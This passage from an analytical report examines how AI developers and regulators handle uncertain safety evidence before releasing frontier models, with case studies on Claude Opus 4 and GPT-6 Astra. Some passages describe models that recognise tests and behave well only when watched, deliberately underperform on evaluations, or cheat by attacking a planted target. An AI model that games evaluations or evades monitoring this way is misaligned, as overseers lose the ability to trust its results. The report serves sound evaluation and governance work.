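OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the idea by dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requiring a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. This is close to the release tiers used here. However, the Safety Advisory Group's role is looser than one might expect, because OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

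At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first would require evidence that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI complained that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories followed, and that its own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A shared standard would address the problem behind the rival-release clause more safely, by raising the rival's safeguards instead of lowering OpenAI's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body, which the same commentator expects by early 2027.

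### Can staff say no?

A dissent report is useful only if someone is willing to write a harsh one. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October 2026 that its problem was its culture, not a missing rule. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

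That same month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee that conduct normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, and that staff no longer knew what was allowed. OpenAI responded in a statement, carried by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns.

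Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right about the dismissals. But the letter's point about fear could be true either way. If employees believe dissent is risky, reviewers will see less evidence against a claim, and the claim may look supported because nobody wanted to report a failed test.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic once had the clearest default restriction of the four companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

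Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and weakened its pledge to pause. Under the old pledge, a pause depended on whether Anthropic had adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause now also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, so the same evidence about a model could lead to a pause one month and not the next.

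Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, justifies the change by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The argument about pace is plausible when rivals are close behind and would not stop too, but it is weaker when several companies adopt the same rule. If two developers are level and each will pause only with a significant lead, neither pauses, even if both would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that could solve this problem, but Anthropic cannot impose them.

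Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. It now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models. It also has rules for external review of the reports and an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates how the company now handles uncertainty. Its main argument about misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend, is a chain of claims with probabilities expressed in words. One claim is that undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim. Anthropic rates two of them as making such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two as making it only "somewhat unlikely".

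Four moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine both the evidence from earlier models and the tests of current ones. Grading the doubt this way is more informative than a pass or fail, but unlike version 2.2, it does not settle how much doubt should stop a release.

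Anthropic has still restricted itself under the newer policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company activated part of the policy in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, criticised Anthropic at the time for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

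Soon afterwards, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training (the first stage of building a model) for its next generation of models from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no incident or substantiated concern had prompted it, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and raise its standards for alignment, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. A rule about inadequate evidence would produce this kind of restriction, but this one came from the chief executive's judgement, and another chief executive could have decided differently.

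### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google also sets an alert threshold below each level, because one round of tests might miss an ability, or a new ability might appear before the next round. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google writes a safety case, and it can't release the model generally until a company governance body finds the case adequate. *All the lab's AI safety plans (2025)*, a comparison of company policies, quotes Google's list of the bodies that approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. They include the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council, both internal.

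The alert threshold works like a safety margin. If the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test and the alert is set at 65, a model that scores 70 triggers a response even though it has not been shown to be dangerous. The framework lets Google decide the size of the gap. An earlier version, from February 2025, also had an exception like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether similar organisations adopted them too.

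Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sorted models by how much they could help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario, Meta would stop its development. If the model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a small research team while working to reduce the risk. Meta could release models below that level, including as downloadable weights.

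The word "uniquely" has the same effect as a rival clause. A model that gives the same dangerous help as one already on the internet would not meet Meta's test for stopping development, because it is not a unique cause of the harm. The framework set firm consequences for models that Meta had classified as dangerous, but let the company decide how to classify doubtful cases.

### The EU Code of Practice

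The strictest general rule on uncertainty comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and covers four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

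A signatory to the Code has to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It first defines measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do. These tiers are levels of danger, not of access. At least one has to be a level the model has not reached, so that there is a limit to stay below. The signatory then compares the model with the tiers, adding a safety margin, and explains why the result is acceptable.

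The safety margin has to account for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The risk itself may change, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, for example because people get around them.

Better evidence can allow a wider release even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a developer considers the risk unacceptable if a model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by 50 percentage points. In the developer's tests, the model raises it by 35 points. The developer estimates that better prompting could add 10 points and later improvements another 10, for a cautious total of 55. The model fails, although no test has shown an effect above 35 points. A more thorough test could reduce the allowance for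 prompting to 3 points, which would lower the total to 48 and let the model pass. The Code does not prescribe such a formula, and adding up the worst case for every uncertainty is only one way to set the cautious figure.

If the risk is unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that it soon will be, the signatory must take measures and then assess the risk again before proceeding. These measures can include adding safeguards, limiting access to the model, keeping it off the market or withdrawing it. The burden of proof is on the signatory, because it may proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable. Greater uncertainty calls for a larger safety margin.

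However, the developer chooses the tiers and the margin, and the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". A company that wanted to release a doubtful model could pick a high threshold and a thin margin and defend both in writing. This is harder because the Commission can examine the reasoning. Under the AI Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that fails to comply. Its enforcement powers over these models date from August 2026. Among the measures described here, only the AI Act gives someone other than the developer the power to stop a release.

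### US laws and voluntary agreements

American rules mostly require companies to publish and report. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities and reduces their risks, and how it reviews this work when deciding whether to deploy a model. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

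SB 53 requires a company to describe how it decides whether to release a model, but it does not require the criteria to be strict. A company could publish a framework that lets its chief executive release any model after considering the evidence, and it would comply as long as the chief executive considered the evidence. The law does not let state officials block a release. But companies must follow the frameworks they publish and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because the state can more easily enforce precise commitments.

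OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. It is less clear that a court would hold the company to practices that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

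California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit comes too late to act as a release gate, though it can punish a developer after an incident and may change its later behavior.

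The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Even the original prohibition might have done little to stop releases with inadequate evidence, because the state would have had to argue that the risk was unreasonable, whereas the EU Code requires the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable.

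The Trump administration has set up a process through which companies can submit powerful models for government review before release. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) describes the process as voluntary, so a developer with weak evidence can choose not to submit its model.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and doesn't give the auditor power to hold back a model if the auditor finds the evidence inadequate.

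OpenAI cited the accord in November when it gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and records. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the agreements gave them less access than employees have, although Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had earlier promised outsiders the same access.

### How each rule treats inadequate evidence

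| Rule | Treatment | What happens when a safety claim is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025, replaced) | Binding restriction | Anthropic treats the model as over the threshold |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 (2026) | Discretion | Anthropic reports its doubts, and whether it pauses depends partly on its lead over rivals |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Discretion | The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, but the chief executive decides |
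| OpenAI's safety cases for training (2026 proposal) | Binding restriction, if OpenAI adopts it in full | Training cannot continue without the documentation, and any senior reviewer can veto it |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Binding above a critical level, discretion below it | General release waits for an approved safety case |
| Meta's framework (2025) | Discretion | Meta decides which risk level applies |
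| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Binding restriction on signatories | The developer adds a safety margin and may not proceed unless the risk is still acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Silence | The developer follows whatever its published framework provides |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Silence | As in California |
| Federal review before release | Silence | The developer can choose not to submit the model |
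| White House accord (2026) | Silence | An auditor examines the company's controls but cannot stop a release |

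## What happens when a danger cannot be ruled out?

Ruling out a danger means showing, with a stated level of confidence, that a model is below a capability threshold. Developers often can't show whether a model is above or below the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models while this was uncertain, with the safeguards they would have used if they had known the models were above the threshold.

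### Three ways for evidence to be missing

Sometimes a danger cannot be ruled out because nobody has run the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute did not complete one set of tests on Astra as an agent and had limited time for its work.

Sometimes a test is too weak to settle whether a danger exists. OpenAI tested whether its models could design DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins, but it scored the designs with a computer model instead of in a laboratory. A rising score could mean that the models had become better at biology or that they were reproducing the scoring model's errors, so OpenAI is retiring the test.

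A test can also become saturated, which means it is so easy for current models that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. For this reason, OpenAI dropped two hacking tests it had used to decide whether a model was High in cybersecurity. If two models each score 99%, one may still be a far better hacker than the other. A saturated test does show that a model has at least the ability it measures, so it can support a restriction but can't justify lifting one.

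The remedy depends on why the danger cannot be ruled out. If a test is missing, a developer may be able to run it in a week. Replacing a saturated test takes longer, because someone has to write problems that the best models fail and that experts can still grade.

### Why a clean result proves little about rare failures

Even a well-designed test can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability p. It then passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

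A team that has seen no failures wants to know the highest failure rate that is still compatible with its result. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 trials, the bound is 1%. The true rate could be zero or nearly 1%, and for some claims a 1% failure rate would be disastrous on a service with millions of users.

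To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 trials, a team needs about 300,000 trials with no failures. If an expert takes five minutes to check each response, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 12 years for one person. One failure raises the requirement to about 470,000 trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a reviewer's belief about a model. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at some worrying rate or that it fails half as often. Suppose a reviewer thinks the two equally likely and then sees no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the worrying rate is 1%, the probability that the model fails at that rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the probability drops only to about 44%. Using half the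 rate as the alternative slightly understates the value of a clean run, but even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the probability would still be 37%.

Clean results are good evidence about common failures. Kaur calculates that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Below a rate of about 0.13%, a single failure is more informative than the clean run.

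For the rarest harms, a larger test set doesn't help enough. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, and the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean run cannot even halve the odds that the model is dangerous. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, because nobody has measured the rate well. But an audit of eight existing test suites in the same paper found them adequate for frequent harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

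A more skilled tester can help much more than a larger test. The failure rate in a test depends on the testing method as well as the model, so a method that draws out harmful answers more often needs fewer trials. Suppose experts could get a dangerous answer out of any dangerous model in 30% of attempts, and never out of a safe one. Nine attempts without a dangerous answer would then be enough, because a dangerous model would pass all nine only 4% of the time. However, testers would need to know the 30% figure, which they can measure only by trying the method on a model already known to be dangerous.

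### When trials are not independent

The rule of three fails if the trials share a cause. Suppose a team writes 30 harmful requests and rewords each one ten times. If a model that refuses one version of a request nearly always refuses the others, the team learns little more from the 300 prompts than it would from 30. The upper bound is then close to 10% instead of 1%.

A more serious case is a model that recognises when it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it notices a test, the results of all the trials depend on that one decision, and even a million trials without a failure are evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, so Kaur treats this as a practical limit on what testing can show.

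Attackers also search for prompts that work rather than choosing requests at random, and they can use software to do it. Even if only one request in 100,000 gets through, an attacker who makes 100,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A bound on the failure rate per request has to allow for how many requests one determined person can send.

Clean test results can also fail to carry over to other situations. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test software to see whether the model would cheat. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the planted target in 55% of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the result did not show that the model would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered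 only two planted targets in an unusual setting.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of fulfilling it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should therefore report test results both with and without safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues, writing for the research group FAR.AI, tried this on four models. They first asked chemistry questions relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and the other three with fewer than 15%.

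Either test alone would have been misleading. o1 and GPT-4o scored similarly on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. On the compliance test, o1 scored similarly to Claude and Gemini, even though it knew more than they did and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. With both results, Bowen and colleagues could say that o1 looked acceptable as a hosted service as long as OpenAI kept its weights secure, and that GPT-4o needed better safeguards.

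The researchers stress that their pass marks, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. They also had no access to the models without safeguards, and mild questions are only a rough substitute for that access. A developer can do better by training a version of the model not to refuse and testing that version.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how much refusals can distort a capability test. The company uses four tests to decide whether a model is High in biology, and compares each score with a threshold based on human experts' performance. It reports each score twice, once as it stands and once with every refusal counted as a success.

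| Test of laboratory knowledge | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On obscure practical knowledge, Astra scores below the threshold if refusals count as wrong answers and above it if they count as successes. Its true score is somewhere in between, since it would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. A team that only counted refusals as wrong answers could mistake good refusal training for a lack of knowledge, and this mistake would matter most if the team then published the model's weights.

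### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards that the ordinary ones, ASL-2, were adequate. But it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. The company decided to give its next most advanced model the ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not tests had shown by then that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them,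 and to start finding their faults.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests. It was better at tasks about acquiring viruses and at using tools over many steps, and its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more concerning. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic's report describes these results without scores, so it doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold.

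From the same tests, Anthropic could not determine whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, but it did determine that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had improved only modestly and did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic observed that models take longer to assess as they get nearer to a threshold.

Anyone could use Opus 4, but classifiers scanned users' inputs and the model's outputs and blocked a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's protections, because someone building a weapon would need help many times over a long project. Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations doing legitimate research from some of the blocking. The company also made the model's weights harder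 to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its network and requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions.

The precaution caused users little inconvenience because Anthropic had prepared for it. If the company had started building classifiers only after seeing the results for Opus 4, it would have had to delay the model or release it without them. Anthropic did not claim the safeguards were perfect. Outside testers had found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company said it had ways to fix them.

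Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if the evaluation showed that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High capability in cybersecurity because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI released both models with the safeguards it requires at that level.

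### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find flaws that the software's makers don't know about in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits, without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

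OpenAI based the announcement on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, and had reached its conclusion only the night before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that this conclusion was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

OpenAI restricted Astra anyway. It paused any internal work on the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would test the model with government agencies and safety organisations. Eleven days later, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. The company let safety research resume first. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20%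 to the computing cost of the work it covered.

It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the precaution alone. OpenAI was also recovering from the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, and paused some training for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. That score did not settle whether Astra was Critical. The flaws were old enough that Astra might have learned about them in training, and in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another that it remembered. The test also supplied the flaws, so it could not show whether Astra could find unknown ones.

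OpenAI got better evidence by building a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public too recently for Astra to have been trained on them. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra in a laboratory on widely used, well-protected software. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of a browser's sandbox. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary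 user account to full control of a protected operating system within 12 hours.

These results closely match the wording of the threshold, because Astra found unknown flaws in real, protected systems and exploited them without human guidance. Two long experiments did more to settle the claim than a perfect score on 41 old problems, which shows the advantage of a well-designed test over a large one.

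Outside evidence made the case look less complete. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, gave it 226 hacking challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, "Elite". OpenAI adds that there were only seven Elite challenges and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

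Seven failures can't rule out much. If the seven targets were independent samples, Astra's success rate on such targets could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. But the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described in detail its own successes against one browser and one operating system. The company still had to use judgement, and it chose the stricter classification.

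OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, the company's access programme for cybersecurity work, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to follow "in the coming days". The wait annoyed some users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

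Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version could review code for security problems but would not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access later to defenders in Daybreak Blue, a part of the programme. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

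Those limits were still tight in November, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. OpenAI offered it to selected customers in Daybreak Red, where models refuse fewer requests. In a test of remote attacks described in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them.

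Astra reached far more people after OpenAI confirmed the danger than while the danger was uncertain. This makes sense because the case for release now depended on safeguards that OpenAI had not finished in August, rather than on Astra lacking the dangerous ability.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and classifiers and account monitoring gave further protection. OpenAI's leaders judged that these safeguards together sufficiently minimised the risk. The model's refusals would not be enough on their own, since an attacker can try again, so the judgement depended on the other layers catching most of what the model let through.

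### Is "cannot rule out" a way to avoid an answer?

A developer that says it cannot rule out a danger appears careful without admitting that its model is dangerous. It can also leave the question open indefinitely. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 but set no date for an answer. OpenAI's system card for Astra says the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology, 14 months after the company took the same position on ChatGPT agent. Scores on three of the four tests in the table above exceeded their thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated.

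An open question can matter if a company has made promises that depend on the answer. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Opus 4 came out, the policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests the company had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It did not argue that the promise was not yet due because Opus 4 was only provisionally at ASL-3, but another company could make that argument. Obsolete also notes that Anthropic judges its own compliance.

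The restrictions are the same whether a danger has been confirmed or just can't be ruled out. Opus 4 had the same classifiers and the same protection for its weights as it would have had after a definite finding. If developers had to prove danger before acting, they would often release the model with ordinary safeguards while the tests continued. A precautionary rating can also be short-lived. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding on Astra's hacking ability in 25 days, and the finding went against the company's commercial interest.

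This reply works only if the developer treats the model as over the threshold for every purpose, including any promises that the threshold triggers. The safeguards must also be as strong as those for a confirmed danger, which outsiders can't easily check.

A developer has more to gain from claiming too readily that it can rule a danger out than from claiming too readily that it cannot. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology because it stayed below the thresholds on four tests of biological design. On one, which involved predicting how well altered viruses would assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On the other three it scored further below the threshold, even in a version trained not to refuse. But three of the tests were new, and OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary. It set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey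 of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that choosing them was difficult. Astra may well be below the Critical level, but because the thresholds are uncertain, the four results are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

A developer could answer most of the objection by publishing, with each precautionary rating, the test that would settle the question and the date by which it expects a result. For Astra's High rating in biology, OpenAI has said that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change its conclusion, but it has not said when it expects the results.

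## When does safety evidence go out of date?

A test result describes one version of a system, used in a particular way by people with particular skills, and it can go out of date when any of these changes. Age alone does not make it out of date. If a company keeps a model's files, it can ask the model the same questions in ten years and expect much the same score. But if the company retrains the model, even a result from earlier that day is out of date.

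Evidence of danger can go out of date too. For example, Astra's attacks on known browser flaws no longer threaten anyone who has since updated the browser. Developers will usually notice when evidence of danger expires, because it is holding back a release, but evidence of safety can expire without inconveniencing them.

### Four causes of staleness

Safety evidence most obviously goes out of date when the model changes. Anthropic's reassuring results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, did not hold for the more capable Claude Opus 4. Smaller changes matter too. Developers often train a finished model further on new material (fine-tuning), train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation) or store its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run (quantisation). Training a model to write better code may also make it better at hacking, so re-testing only the abilities the developer meant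 to change isn't enough.

A system can become more dangerous if the developer changes its tools, instructions or terms of access, even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the example of letting customers fine-tune a model. A customer could then train away the model's refusals, and an earlier test of those refusals would no longer reflect what customers can get from the model.

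Safety evidence can go out of date even when the system hasn't changed, because testers learn to get more out of it. For example, a model may solve harder problems when asked to reason in steps. This could be a weakness in OpenAI's proposal to base capability thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more useful to an attacker without crossing a threshold, unless the other tests OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity detected the change.

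Such evidence can go out of date even though the model had the ability all along. As long as nobody knew how to draw the ability out, attackers couldn't use it, and the claim that the model was safe to release was true. But if attackers already knew a method that the testers had overlooked, the evidence was inadequate from the start.

Finally, the threats and users around a system can change. A system that resisted every jailbreak known in March may still fail against a better one published in April. Evidence can also go out of date when ordinary users start asking different questions. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gives an illustrative example of a chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents. Its factual error rate rises from 2% to 5% over several weeks,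 probably because users have begun asking about topics that the documents cover poorly.

Safety evidence can go out of date when the baseline behind it changes. OpenAI avoids this by comparing the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. With current tools as the baseline, the same model would seem less dangerous each year as other companies' chatbots improved, and old results would need recalculating. The fixed baseline keeps results comparable, but it doesn't measure how much the model adds to the danger today.

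### Expiry by date and by event

A developer can set evidence to expire on a certain date or after certain events. The signed release records that SAGE proposes use both.

Giving evidence a fixed expiry date is simple, but the evidence can go stale before that date. Suppose a company reviews its evidence every six months. If something invalidates a result at a random time between reviews, the company relies on the stale result for three months on average. If the company also updates its model every month, it releases most of the updates between reviews.

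A fixed date can also force a company to repeat work when nothing has changed. While the EU's Code of Practice was still a draft, a lobbying submission to the German parliament's register argued that reports every six months would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. It proposed that companies update their reports only after major changes in a model's risk.

Expiry by event avoids both problems, but only if someone notices the event. A developer can program its release software to detect changes to the model and its tools, because it makes those changes itself. New threats and new ways of drawing out a model's abilities are harder to notice because they mostly arise outside the company, and a criminal group that finds a jailbreak, for example, has no reason to disclose it.

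It is sensible to let safety evidence expire on a set date or after a known change, whichever comes first. The date mainly covers changes that nobody at the company has noticed. The re-test has to use current methods. If a team repeats April's test in October with the same prompts, it will learn whether the model has changed but not whether attacks developed since April would work.

### Re-testing at Anthropic and OpenAI

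Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used both kinds of trigger. The company committed to testing a model in training each time its "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew fourfold. It also committed to re-testing every three months to account for better fine-tuning and prompting.

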